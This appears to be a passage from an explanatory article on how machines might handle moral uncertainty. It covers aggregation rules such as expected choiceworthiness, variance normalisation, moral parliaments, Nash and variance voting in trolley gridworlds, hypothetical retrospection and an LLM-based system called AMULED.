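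But not every moral theory supplies magnitudes. Kantian ethics sorts acts into those that satisfy the Categorical Imperative and those that violate it, and does not imply that murder is ten times as wrong as lying. Some other views reject maximising altogether. For theories that only rank options, MacAskill has proposed treating the theories as voters, with their credences as voting weights, and using the Borda count. An option earns one point for every option ranked below it. In the example, A earns 2 points on Theory 1 and none on Theory 2, B earns 1 on each, and C earns 2 on Theory 2 alone:

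A: 0.6 × 2 = 1.2

B: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.0

C: 0.4 × 2 = 0.8

A wins, because the count doesn't reflect the fact that B is nearly as good as A on Theory 1 and far better on Theory 2. The Borda count also has a well-known fault, which is that options nobody would choose can affect the result. Suppose the agent gains an option D, which scores 7 on Theory 1 and 79 on Theory 2, just below B on both. A now gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points, while B gets 2 on each theory and so 2 overall, and the agent switches from A to B. A designer could therefore alter a machine's decisions by listing near-copies of an option.

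### Equal range and equal variance

Where theories do supply scores, a designer can normalise them, rescaling each theory's scores by a fixed rule, and then apply MEC. Ted Lockhart proposed in 2000 that every theory's best available option should get the same score, and so should every theory's worst. With the worst at 0 and the best at 1, the options score 1, 0.8 and 0 on Theory 1 and 0, 0.8 and 1 on Theory 2, so B has the highest expected score, 0.8.

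Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance, the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean. Theory 1's scores have a mean of 6 and differ from it by 4, 2 and −6. Their variance is (16 + 4 + 36) / 3, or about 18.7, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 4.32. Theory 2's standard deviation is 43.2. Measured in standard deviations from the mean, the scores are 0.93, 0.46 and −1.39 on Theory 1 and −1.39, 0.46 and 0.93 on Theory 2, and B again ranks first.

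| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEC on the raw scores | 6 | 36.8 | 40 | C |
| MEC with equal ranges | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | B |
| MEC with equal variances | 0 | 0.46 | −0.46 | B |
| My Favourite Theory | 10 | 8 | 0 | A |
| Borda count | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | A |

The two kinds of normalisation agree here because Theory 2 uses the same three scores as Theory 1, multiplied by ten and assigned to the options in reverse order, so any measure of spread would set w at 0.1. The methods disagree when the theories' scores cluster differently. For example, a two-level theory might score 50 options at 0 and 50 at 1, as a simple view about rights might, while an outlier theory scores one option at 0, one at 1 and the other 98 close to 0.5. Their ranges are equal, but their standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.07. Normalising by range lets the two-level theory determine most decisions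 between options it scores differently. Normalising by variance makes the outlier theory's gaps between options about seven times as large relative to the two-level theory's.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use an example to argue against giving every moral theory the same range of value. Sophie has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. If the two theories have equal ranges, lying is as wrong on the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is on the utilitarian one. Sophie would therefore have to tell the truth, even if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001%.

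Amartya Sen and Andrew Sepielli objected that equalising the range is arbitrary, since one could equally well equalise the distance from the worst score to the mean, or from the mean to the best. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues answer that those alternatives favour some theories for no reason. Suppose one theory scores nine options at 10 and one at 0, while its mirror image scores nine at 0 and one at 10. The best score is 1 above the mean on the original theory and 9 above it on the mirror image. Equalising those distances would make every gap on the original count nine times as much as the same gap on the mirror image.

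They apply the standard of "equal say", which means that theories with equal credence should have equal influence on decisions. They make this precise with a geometric argument, a version of which Cotton-Barratt had already given in *Geometric reasons for normalising variance to aggregate preferences* (2013). The argument treats a theory's scores as the coordinates of a point, so Theory 1 becomes the point (10, 8, 0) in three-dimensional space. A theory that gives every option the same score has no influence on any choice. These uniform theories form a straight line through points such as (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1).

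In this picture, a theory's influence is its distance from the nearest point on that line. For Theory 1, that point is (6, 6, 6), because its mean score is 6, and by Pythagoras's theorem the distance is √(4² + 2² + 6²), or about 7.5. For Theory 2, the distance is about 75. For a fixed number of options, the distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's scores, so theories at the same distance have the same variance.

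The argument for equalising variances depends on measuring distance in a straight line. Adding up the differences along each axis instead would favour equalising the average distance from the median score, and taking only the largest difference would favour equal ranges. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that straight-line distance is not obviously the right measure, so they add an argument about voting power. They argue that if nobody knows how an agent will divide its credence among theories, a tiny increase in the credence of any theory should improve the agent's expected choice by the same amount, as measured by that theory. They prove that only equal variances meet this condition.

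A variance also depends on which options are included in the calculation. If only the options now available count, the scale changes from one decision to the next. Removing C from the example, although the agent was not going to choose it, leaves only A and B, and every normalisation rule makes the gap between them the same size for each theory. A then beats B by 0.6 to 0.4. With three equally credible theories that rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, the agent chooses in a cycle when offered two options at a time, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Rescaling within each decision also prevents a lie from mattering a great deal on a Kantian view and very little on a utilitarian one.

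Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore calculate the variance over every set of options the agent might face, weighted by how probable the agent would have considered each set before it had any evidence. This keeps the scale fixed, but hardly anyone could do the calculation. They defend the method as a criterion of correct choice, not as a procedure for making choices. That is little help to an engineer, although Ecoffet and Lehman have built a variance-based vote into learning agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that there may be no principled way to assign weights to infinitely many possible options.

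Another objection is that theories may not deserve an equal say. It is hard to see how anyone could be unfair to a theory in the way they could be unfair to a person. If little is at stake according to a theory, inflating its scores misrepresents it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether we can learn anything about how theories really compare from giving them equal say. They find equal say more persuasive as a way to proceed when no true comparison exists, or when the true comparison would let a few high-stakes theories decide everything.

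### When a tiny credence decides everything

Under MEC, a moral theory with almost no credence can determine the decision if its scores are large enough, as in the example of the animatronic figures. Philosophers call this fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such et al., 2023) illustrates it with a firefighting robot in a smoke-filled hallway. The robot has time to deal with only one of two rooms. In the right-hand room, a collapsed person will die unless the robot controls the flames. The left-hand room is shut, and there is a 50% chance that its four residents are still inside.

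A utilitarian theory scores the left room −1 and the right room −2, because going left saves two people in expectation and going right saves one. A deontological theory treats the rescue of someone in immediate danger as an overriding duty, and scores the left room −10,000 and the right room −1,000. The robot's credence in utilitarianism is 0.99:

Left: 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −100.99

Right: 0.99 × (−2) + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −11.98

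The robot goes to the room on the right, even though it is 99% sure of the theory that favours the left. If the theories' scores were normalised to equal ranges, the left room would score 0.99 and the right room 0.01, so the robot would go left. Szabo and colleagues reject this remedy because they assume that the theories already share a meaningful scale, on which some duties really are enormously weighty. They look instead for a better way to combine the scores.

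One way to put rival moral theories on a common scale is to treat moral uncertainty as a problem of social welfare aggregation, in which economists rank policies using numbers for how well off each person would be. Theories take the place of people, actions take the place of policies, and each theory is weighted by its credence. A group of theories is "dominant" if the final ranking of actions matches the one the group would produce alone and differs from the one the remaining theories would produce alone.

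Dominance can be harmless. When two theories with equal credence exactly cancel out, a third may reasonably break the tie even if its credence is 0.01. Szabo and colleagues therefore call a rule fanatical only if added theories can always dominate it. A rule is k-fanatical if, for any starting theories and any set of actions, one can add theories with a total credence of at most k that dominate the result. They call a rule Pascalian, after Pascal's wager, if it is k-fanatical for every k between 0 and 0.5.

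They prove that MEC is Pascalian. So is maximin, which ignores credences and picks the action whose lowest score on any theory is highest. They also propose two alternatives to MEC:

- *Highest k-trimmed mean.* For each action, the agent discards the lowest scores and the highest scores, up to a total credence of k at each end, and averages the rest. Theories with a combined credence of k or less cannot make this rule fanatical, but theories with more than k can. With k at 0.1, the firefighting robot discards the deontological scores and goes left.
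- *Highest median.* The agent picks the action with the highest middle score, where at most half the credence lies with theories that score the action higher and at most half with theories that score it lower. This rule is not fanatical for any k.

Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that the median has a serious drawback. Once a theory's credence exceeds 0.5, that theory alone determines the result, however much is at stake under the others. In the three-option example, the median rule picks A, as My Favourite Theory does, and it would still pick A if Theory 2 scored A at minus one million.

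Szabo and colleagues suggest trimming with a moderate k as a compromise, but this works poorly when an agent has few theories. For any k below 0.4, the agent in the example discards nothing and picks C, as MEC does on the raw scores. At 0.4 or above, it discards Theory 2 and picks A. It never picks B, which is nearly the best option on both theories.

Some philosophers think that fanatical conclusions may be correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an argument that compares two gambles affecting n people. One is certain to benefit a single person, chosen at random. The other has a 1/n chance of benefiting all n people, each by slightly more. Each person has the same chance of benefiting either way but would gain more from the second gamble, so it looks better for everyone. If n is huge, choosing it is fanatical, because it means giving up a guaranteed benefit for a tiny chance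 of an enormous one.

Ignoring small probabilities is also a problem, because many small risks add up to a large one. But a fanatical agent can value a gamble more than any of its possible results, and will sometimes accept a loss to avoid information, which would be a problem in a machine that is supposed to learn.

### A parliament of theories

In the 2009 post in which he doubted that moral uncertainty fitted into expected utility theory, Bostrom outlined an alternative he had worked on with Toby Ord. The agent imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, believing that an option's chance of being chosen equals its share of the votes. But the option with the most votes always wins, and the agent acts on it. The false belief gives a majority a reason to bargain, and the actual rule means the agent never has to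 act on the result of a lottery.

In the three-option example, Theory 1 has 60 delegates and Theory 2 has 40. If they all vote for their own best option, they expect A with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.4, which is worth 6 on Theory 1's scale and 40 on Theory 2's. B is worth 8 and 80 on those scales, so both groups do better by voting for B, and it wins unanimously. The delegates never compare the two scales, so multiplying Theory 2's scores by a thousand would not affect the outcome. A theory also cannot gain delegates by treating every issue as extremely important, which limits fanaticism.

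Bostrom's example is a person with a credence of 0.9 in egoism and 0.1 in total utilitarianism. The utilitarian delegates give way on most issues in exchange for getting their way on the few that matter most to them, so the person might live selfishly but donate part of their income to research on existential risks. He described the model as a kind of metaphor that was not exactly correct and left much undetermined.

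Newberry and Ord, who develop the model, argue that it can find compromises that MEC misses. Suppose B scored only 4.5 on Theory 1 and 45 on Theory 2. MEC would then reject B at every value of w, because A beats it when w is small and C beats it when w is large. This is not obviously a mistake, because tossing a coin between A and C is worth 5 on Theory 1 and 50 on Theory 2, which is better than B on both, at least for theories that are neutral about risk.

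The parliament also has the problems of voting. Delegates of the three theories that rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B would again prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by a two-thirds majority. Voting on each decision separately can therefore lead an agent to make a series of choices that is worse on every theory than another available series. A single vote covering all the decisions the agent will ever face would prevent this, but nobody could work out its result. Newberry and Ord consider intransitivity almost unavoidable for a method that avoids fanaticism. They also concede that fully specifying the parliament's rules may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

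*A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2023) makes the idea more precise by replacing the voting with a version of the Nash solution from bargaining theory. In its basic form, the Nash solution picks the option with the highest product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. One way to include credences is to use them as exponents. If both theories get 0 without a deal, B's product is 8^0.6 × 80^0.4, or about 20, while A and C each give one theory a gain of 0, so their products are 0. Changing Theory 2's unit multiplies every product by the same factor, so it cannot change the choice. But the designer now has to decide what would happen without a deal, and that decision can change which option wins.

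### Whether there is a common unit to find

Sceptics hold that no value of w is correct. The philosopher John Broome argues that each theory of value has its own units and that most of these theories cannot be compared. When two rival theories are compared, at least one is false, and it is hard to see what fact could determine how much a killing would have mattered if a false theory had been true. Gracely concludes that an agent should follow its favourite theory, and Hedden concludes that moral uncertainty does not affect what anyone ought to do.

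One reply is to start from what the theories have in common. Suppose an agent is unsure whether only welfare has value or whether beauty does too. It can give a unit of welfare the same value on both views and be uncertain only about the value of beauty. This seems right where theories overlap, but it offers no obvious way to compare utilitarianism with Kantian ethics. Even when theories do overlap, the result can depend on which point of agreement is used to set the scale, as it did when total and average utilitarianism agreed about one-person worlds.

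MacAskill and colleagues suggest that every theory places its options on a single scale of choiceworthiness. Two theories could then rank all actions and gambles the same way and still differ, because one places its options twice as far apart as the other does. Critics ask whether these would really be different theories, and what evidence could support one over the other.

Carr argued in 2020 that an agent can avoid intertheoretic comparisons by spreading its credence over normative hypotheses that do not amount to whole theories, and maximising expected value across those. The mine robot, for example, might consider only how bad it is to kill someone compared with failing to prevent a death. Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons*, replies that the agent still has to justify its comparisons of value, because that problem is not specific to theories.

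A version of the mine case supports Aboodi. Suppose the robot has a credence of 0.6 that a killing is as bad as one unprevented death, and 0.4 that it is as bad as 15. If the robot measures badness in unprevented deaths, the killing has an expected badness of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 15 = 6.6. That is worse than five deaths, so the robot leaves the roof alone. If it measures badness in killings, the five deaths are as bad as five killings on the first hypothesis and a third of a killing on the second, so their expected badness is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1/3, or about 3.1. That is worse than one killing, so the robot brings down the roof. The decision depends on whether a death or a killing keeps the same value across the hypotheses, which the robot's credences do not determine. Aboodi nevertheless believes that agents can use Carr's method in practice.

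Riedener (2020) proposes in *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty* to derive comparisons between axiologies, which are theories about what is better or worse, from judgements about what is better in the light of one's uncertainty. Riedener proves a theorem that assumes each axiology and the overall ranking of options satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. It also assumes that the overall ranking meets a Pareto condition, which says roughly that an option is better overall if it is better on one axiology and worse on none. Under these assumptions, the overall ranking maximises expected value on a scale that is unique in the relevant respects. Riedener (2021) develops the approach at book length in *Uncertain Values*.

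The method resembles the one used to find Bangkok's utility. Suppose an outcome E scores 0 on both theories in the three-option example. After careful thought, the agent judges that A for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with a 3/8 chance of C and a 5/8 chance of E. A is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the gamble is worth 3/8 × 0.4 × 100w = 15w. These are equal, so w must be 0.4. With this value of w, B scores 17.6, C scores 16 and A scores 6, so the agent should choose B.

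A single clear judgement can fix w, which then settles many cases where the agent has no clear view. MEC is therefore still useful, though it may seem circular that it needs some of the rankings it was supposed to produce. A more serious worry is that two conscientious people could judge differently and so arrive at different exchange rates. For a machine, the judgements would have to come from its designer or from people the designer consults.

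A designer may also be unsure which of these rules is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Weatherson argues that handling this doubt requires a further rule, which then requires another, without end. He considers this regress fatal to the whole project. Trammell has shown that, under moderately strong assumptions, the different rules come to rank the options alike at higher levels of the regress, so an agent could eventually be sure which option is best while still unsure which rule is correct.

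## Moral uncertainty in machines that act over many steps

The rules for combining moral theories choose among complete options, such as three dishes or two burning rooms. Robots seldom face such choices. The mine robot chooses a turn of its wheels or a stroke of its drill, and cannot directly choose "five miners live and one dies". Each movement matters mostly because of the situation it leads to. Ecoffet and Lehman observe that philosophers' proposals about moral uncertainty typically leave this out, and they adapted the proposals for the agents in their trolley gridworlds.

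Instead of a reward function, the agent has a choiceworthiness function W_i(s, a, s′) for each moral theory i, where s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. The designer also assigns each theory a credence C_i.

### What an action is worth when theories share control

Reinforcement learning agents often compare actions by their Q-values. An action's Q-value is the total score the agent can expect if it takes that action now and then follows its policy. Ecoffet and Lehman give each theory its own version:

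Q_i(s, a) = E[ Σ_t γ_i^t × W_i(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ], starting from s_0 = s and a_0 = a

E is the expected value, t counts the steps, and γ_i is the theory's discount factor, which is set to 1 because the episodes are short. Every later action in the sum comes from the compromise policy, which the agent follows after taking all the theories into account. A theory's Q-value therefore reflects what the agent will do next, even if another theory determines those actions.

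In one gridworld, a trolley is heading for several people, and the agent can stop it by pushing a large man onto the tracks. A guard protects the man, so the agent has to lie to the guard first. The lie doesn't change the utilitarian function's value. It is bad under the deontological function, but much less bad than the push.

Suppose that five people are on the track and the agent has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism. For simplicity, suppose also that the theories share a scale, on which deontology subtracts 1 point for the lie and 8 for the push. Once the agent has lied, pushing the man gains 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 points and loses 0.4 × 8 = 3.2, so the agent won't push and the lie will have achieved nothing.

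Q-learning, a standard training method, gets this wrong if it trains each theory's values separately. It values each action as if the agent will go on to do what is best under that theory, so the utilitarian function counts the lie as saving four people. The lie then appears to gain 2.4 points and lose only 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so the agent lies to the guard, but it then leaves the man where he is. Researchers call this mistake the illusion of control, and Ecoffet and Lehman's agents often made it when trained this way.

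Ecoffet and Lehman's remedy, Variance-SARSA, updates each theory's values using the action a′ that the agent actually takes in the next state. The update target is W_i(s, a, s′) + γ_i × Q_i(s′, a′). In the example, the lie now has no value under the utilitarian function, and the agent doesn't tell it. Agents trained this way rarely told the pointless lie, and Ecoffet and Lehman attribute the exceptions to instability in training.

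If the theories shared a scale, the designer could avoid the problem by applying MEC at every step, using the credence-weighted sum of their functions as an ordinary reward. Ecoffet and Lehman tried this on the classic trolley problem, where diverting the trolley harms one person and doing nothing harms X people. The result depended on the scale of the deontological scores, as it must under MEC. With five people on the track, multiplying those scores by ten raises the utilitarian credence needed to divert the trolley from 0.2 to about 0.71. Ecoffet and Lehman recommend MEC for merging comparable theories, and a vote among the rest.

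### Nash voting

The vote should follow a principle that Ecoffet and Lehman call Proportional Say, which extends "equal say" to theories with unequal credences. In Nash voting, their first algorithm, a separate neural network represents each theory, and the networks compete for control of the agent. They all start an episode with the same voting budget. Each step then works as follows:

1. Each network casts a vote on every available action, positive to support it or negative to oppose it.
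2. The program multiplies each network's votes by the credence in its theory and adds them up. The agent takes the action with the highest total.
3. The program deducts the absolute size of each network's votes from its budget. If a network tries to spend more than it has left, the program shrinks its votes to fit, and the network has nothing to spend for the rest of the episode.

Each network learns to collect as much choiceworthiness as possible according to its own theory. The goal of training is a Nash equilibrium, in which no network could do better by changing only its own strategy.

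Credence scales the votes rather than the budgets, because scaling the budgets would make the result depend on how the designer counts theories. Suppose a vote of size v uses v² of a network's budget, and the budgets are 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology. The networks can then cast votes of √0.6, or about 0.77, and √0.4, or about 0.63, so utilitarianism wins. If the designer splits deontology into two versions that agree about the case, each with a budget of 0.2, their votes add up to 2 × √0.2, or about 0.89, and deontology wins.

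In the gridworlds, the trolley moves one cell to the right at each step. The agent diverts it by standing on a switch when it reaches a fork in the track. The theories' scores for the possible results are these:

| Gridworld | Theory | Push the large man | Divert the trolley | Do nothing | Trigger doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Utilitarian | n/a | −1 | −X | n/a |
| Classic | Deontological | n/a | −1 | 0 | n/a |
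| Double | Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −X | n/a |
| Double | Deontological | −4 | −1 | 0 | n/a |
| Doomsday | Utilitarian | n/a | −1 | −X | −300 |
| Doomsday | Deontological | n/a | −1 | 0 | −10 |

During training, the program drew X at random between 1 and 10 for every episode. Ecoffet and Lehman then ran the agent on 300 splits of credence for each of 300 values of X and mapped its decisions. Each map comes from a single training run, and where training never settled, they picked the map they considered most representative. The maps therefore show how an agent's decisions vary with credence and X better than they show how reliably training produces that pattern.

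In the classic trolley problem, the agent always followed the theory with the higher credence. At a credence of 0.51 in deontology, it would let the trolley hit the people on the track whether there were two or ten. Each network had only one decision to vote on, so it used its whole voting budget whether the stakes were high or low. Ecoffet and Lehman then put two trolley problems in one episode and gave the networks no information about how many people would be at risk in the second. Saving budget was now useful when few people were at risk in the first, and the agent's decisions became somewhat sensitive to the stakes.

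In the double problem, the agent can compromise by diverting the trolley, which harms two people. This is nearly the best result on the utilitarian function when X is large, and it avoids the push, which is by far the worst result on the deontological one. Apart from minor artefacts, the agent never chose this compromise. The network whose theory had more credence could predict its opponent's votes and counter them exactly, so its preferred option always won. In another experiment, Ecoffet and Lehman sometimes replaced a network's theory with an artificial one during training, so that neither network could identify its opponent's theory. With this change, the agent occasionally compromised.

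Nash voting was also hard to train. When an episode contained two double trolley problems, the agent's decisions kept changing, and it is unclear whether any equilibrium exists. Ecoffet and Lehman also worry, though they did not test this, that a network might learn to steer the agent into emergencies where the stakes are high under a rival theory, to use up that theory's budget.

### Variance voting

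Both faults come from tactical voting, in which a network puts its whole budget behind an action that its theory favours only slightly. Variance voting, the second algorithm, leaves no room for tactics, because it calculates the votes directly from the Q-values:

μ_i(s) = (1/k) × Σ_a Q_i(s, a)

σ_i² = E_s[ (1/k) × Σ_a (Q_i(s, a) − μ_i(s))² ]

π(s) = argmax_a Σ_i C_i × (Q_i(s, a) − μ_i(s)) / √(σ_i² + ε)

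Here k is the number of actions, and μ_i(s) is the mean of theory i's Q-values in state s. The variance σ_i² is an average over all the states the agent encounters under its policy π. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero when a theory's Q-values are the same for all actions in each state.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues defended normalisation by variance for single choices, and the formula extends it to sequences. Ecoffet and Lehman also derive the formula from Nash voting. They let each network choose only the scale and zero point of its votes, which must otherwise match its Q-values, and they deduct the square of each vote from the network's voting budget. If the sequence of states is fixed in advance, setting the zero point at the mean uses the least budget. The largest votes the budget allows are then the Q-values' distances from the mean, divided by σ_i.

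In the gridworlds, variance voting was sensitive to the stakes even when an episode contained one decision, because the variance was averaged over varied episodes. Suppose instead that the variance comes from the classic choice alone, where the two options differ by X − 1 points on the utilitarian function and by 1 point on the deontological one. With only two options, the gap between them is always two standard deviations on each function. The agent would then follow the theory with the higher credence whatever the value of X, as it does under Nash voting.

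If X instead varies evenly between 1 and 10, the average utilitarian variance is 6.75 and the standard deviation is about 2.6. A gap of nine points now counts for nine times as much as a gap of one. The agent needs a utilitarian credence of about 0.84 to divert the trolley from two people, 0.57 from five and 0.37 from ten. The designer's choice of training episodes therefore affects how the agent treats each emergency. If X ranged from 1 to 100, the agent would need a utilitarian credence of about 0.93 to divert the trolley from five people, because five would be small compared with most values of X in its training.

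Variance voting also leads to the compromise in the double problem. With five people at risk and the variance calculated from that one decision, both theories have a standard deviation of 1.7. Diverting the trolley scores 1 point lower than pushing the man on the utilitarian function and 3 points higher on the deontological one. Compared with doing nothing, it scores 3 points higher on the utilitarian function and 1 point lower on the deontological one. The agent therefore diverts the trolley at any utilitarian credence between 0.25 and 0.75. Ecoffet and Lehman's trained agents also compromised when the credences were fairly close, and did so more often as X rose.

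The method is circular because the policy depends on the variances, which in turn depend on the states the policy visits. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a case in which training can never settle. An agent with two equally credible theories must choose between two routes, and each theory favours a different route by 100 points. Whichever route the agent takes, the states along it have less variance for the theory that favours the other route. That theory's votes then grow slightly larger, and the agent switches routes. Choosing by coin toss would be stable, but Variance-SARSA cannot learn such a policy. The variances did settle in the trolley gridworlds.

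### An option that no theory supports

The doomsday gridworld adds an action that harms a great many people. It has the worst score on both functions, so no agent with credence in these two theories would take it, but its presence still changes what a variance-voting agent does.

Take a single state with five people at risk, and let p be the credence in utilitarianism. Without doomsday, the utilitarian scores are −1 for diverting the trolley and −5 for doing nothing, with a standard deviation of 2. The deontological scores are −1 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The gap is two standard deviations on each theory:

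Votes for diverting exceed votes for doing nothing if p × 2 > (1 − p) × 2, so p must be above 0.5

With doomsday, the utilitarian scores are −1, −5 and −300, and their standard deviation is about 140. The four-point gap between diverting and doing nothing shrinks to 4/140, or 0.029 standard deviations. The deontological scores are −1, 0 and −10, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so the one-point gap shrinks only to 0.222:

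Votes for diverting exceed votes for doing nothing if p × 0.029 > (1 − p) × 0.222, so p must be above about 0.89

At a utilitarian credence of 0.8, the agent saves the five people if doomsday is impossible and lets the trolley hit them if it is possible. Averaging the variance over values of X between 1 and 10 does not help much, because the credence needed to save five people then rises from 0.57 to 0.89.

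Deleting any option that is worse than another on every theory before calculating the variances would repair this, but Ecoffet and Lehman argue that a third theory that favoured doomsday, even with a tiny credence, would bring the option back. They also mention counting only the actions that the policy takes, but did not test this. Nash voting doesn't have the problem, because a network need not use its voting budget to vote against an action that no other network votes for.

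This fault seems more serious for real robots than for agents in a grid. A robot can nearly always make some disastrous movement, such as driving over the injured miner. The way a designer lists and scores such movements would affect how the robot resolves unrelated dilemmas.

### Arrow's theorem

Ecoffet and Lehman connect these faults to a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. It concerns rules that combine several rankings of three or more options into one. They state three of the properties one would want from such a rule in terms of theories and actions:

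- *Non-dictatorship.* The outcome does not simply follow one theory chosen in advance.
- *Pareto efficiency.* If every theory ranks action A above action B, the agent does not choose B.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* If the agent chooses A over B, adding another action does not make it choose B.

Arrow proved that any deterministic rule with the second and third properties must be a dictatorship. His theorem does not apply to MEC on a genuine common scale, because MEC uses information about how the theories' units compare, which Arrow's voters do not provide. Without a common scale, a designer has to decide which property to give up.

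Variance voting is Pareto efficient because it maximises a weighted sum of the theories' Q-values, so an action that is better on every theory always gets a higher total. The doomsday case shows that variance voting lacks independence. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect, but have not proved, that Nash voting has independence but lacks Pareto efficiency, since players in a Nash equilibrium can all end up worse off than necessary. They report that most writers consider Pareto efficiency more important than independence.

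*Accounting for Context (2026)* describes a method that gives up a weak form of Pareto efficiency for a different reason. It adjusts the credences to the context of each action, so if the choice is between a left room and a right room, a theory can have a different credence for each room. Suppose A scores 10 on one theory and 2 on another, while B scores 9 and 1. Both theories favour A, but if the credences are 0.2 and 0.8 for A and 0.8 and 0.2 for B, A's total is 3.6 and B's is 7.4. A rule that ranks B first here is hard to defend as a compromise between the theories, whatever the reason for the adjustment.

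An agent could also avoid Arrow's theorem by choosing at random. Under the best-known random rule, the agent draws one theory, with a probability equal to its credence in that theory, and follows it. This rule never selects a compromise, even one that scores 99 out of 100 under each of two opposed theories. It is also dangerous in a machine that makes many decisions. If the agent draws again at every step and has a credence of 0.001 in a theory that favours shutting down the internet forever, the chance that it tries to do so within 1,000 steps is about 63%.

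### Hypothetical retrospection

Some researchers use argument instead of voting. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, object that voting is poorly suited to comparing utilitarian scores with deontological verdicts, which tend to classify an act only as permissible or impermissible. They build on a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which an agent imagines looking back on its choice from the end of each possible course of events and asks whether the choice was defensible.

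In Hansson's example, an agent chooses between an apple and a coin toss that wins a holiday in Hawaii on heads and nothing on tails. If the agent tosses the coin and loses, it can still defend its choice, because it had a good chance of something far better than an apple. If it takes the apple, it has no such defence for passing up the toss. The agent should therefore toss the coin, and it can reach this conclusion without deciding how many apples a holiday is worth.

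Kolker and colleagues turn this into a program. The designer supplies the possible courses of events, or branches, that could follow each action, with their probabilities. For each branch, the program constructs an argument that the action was acceptable. A branch of another action defeats that argument if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

- Did this branch violate a moral principle that the other branch did not?
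- Did this action have a greater probability of violating the principle than the other action?

The second question protects an agent that took a reasonable risk and was unlucky. Under utilitarianism, the two questions are whether the other branch had more utility and whether the other action had more expected utility. The program adds up the probabilities of each action's undefeated branches and chooses the action with the highest total.

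The test case is a university library system. A student is revising the night before an exam, and the system can identify a useful book from other students' loans. If it recommends the book, there is a 0.6 chance that the student uses it. The student passes with probability 0.7 with the book and 0.3 without it, so the recommendation raises the chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.54. There is also a 0.05 chance that the other students discover how the system used their data.

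If only the exam matters, the system recommends the book. It still does so if a discovery is as bad as a pass is good, because the expected utility of recommending is 0.54 − 0.05 = 0.49, against 0.3 for staying silent. If a discovery is five times as bad, the expected utility of recommending falls to 0.54 − 0.25 = 0.29, and the system stays silent. Kolker and colleagues then again counted only the exam, but added a deontological rule against misusing data. Recommending the book breaks this rule in every branch, so it cannot be defended in any of them. Silence can be defended only in the branch where the student passes anyway, which has a probability of 0.3, but that is enough for the system to choose it.

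With a single utilitarian theory and one scale of utility, the program selects the action with the highest expected utility, because no other action can defeat it. It departs from this rule only when the designer adds duties, or sorts utilities into classes and treats one class as immeasurably more important than another. Such classes can lead to a kind of fanaticism, because the higher class takes priority however unlikely its outcomes are. Kolker and colleagues say this needs careful handling, and that combining incompatible theories can produce "worst of both worlds" solutions.

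The procedure also does not use credences. In the original mine case, the principle of not killing counts against bringing down the roof, and the four extra deaths count against doing nothing. Each action defeats the other on one theory, so they tie. They would tie whether the robot's credence in utilitarianism was 0.9 or 0.1.

The library system makes one decision and relies on someone else to list the branches. A later extension of the approach, called a Multi-Moral Markov Decision Process, plans over many steps. It replaces the single reward function with several moral theories, which the designer puts in a weak lexicographic order. The order is lexicographic because a lower-ranked theory matters only when the theories above it do not settle the question, and weak because theories can share a rank. If the mine robot's designer ranks the ban on killing first, the robot leaves the roof alone,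 even if a thousand miners are in the lower gallery. If the two theories share a rank, the tie remains.

### Larger tasks and language models

Ecoffet and Lehman named more complex and realistic environments as an important next step. *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making* (Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan, 2025) took a step in that direction with a system called AMULED, which doesn't require anyone to write a choiceworthiness function. The agent first learns its task in the ordinary way. A language model then assesses the available actions from consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care and social justice perspectives, dividing a total belief of 1 among the actions for each perspective. The program merges the five sets of beliefs into a reward and retrains the agent on it, with a penalty for straying too far from the behaviour it learned first.

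The merging method comes from engineering, where it combines readings from several sensors. It measures how much each perspective disagrees with the others and reduces the influence of the outliers. This makes sense for sensors, because a reading that disagrees with four others probably comes from a faulty instrument. It is harder to justify in ethics, where a perspective that stands alone may be the only one that captures what is wrong with an action. Proportional Say would give that perspective influence in proportion to its credence.

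Dubey and colleagues tested AMULED on two tasks. In the first, a robot crosses an eight-by-eight grid to fetch milk and should pass through the cells of five crying babies to soothe them, while avoiding six sleeping ones. The agent learned this almost perfectly, although a reward written by hand worked better. In the second, a car on a five-lane road should avoid collisions, change lanes as little as possible and rescue elderly people trapped in traffic. In this task, AMULED balanced the goals better than the alternatives, including the handwritten reward. Both tasks are simple, since the agent perceives only eight numbers in the first and six in the second.

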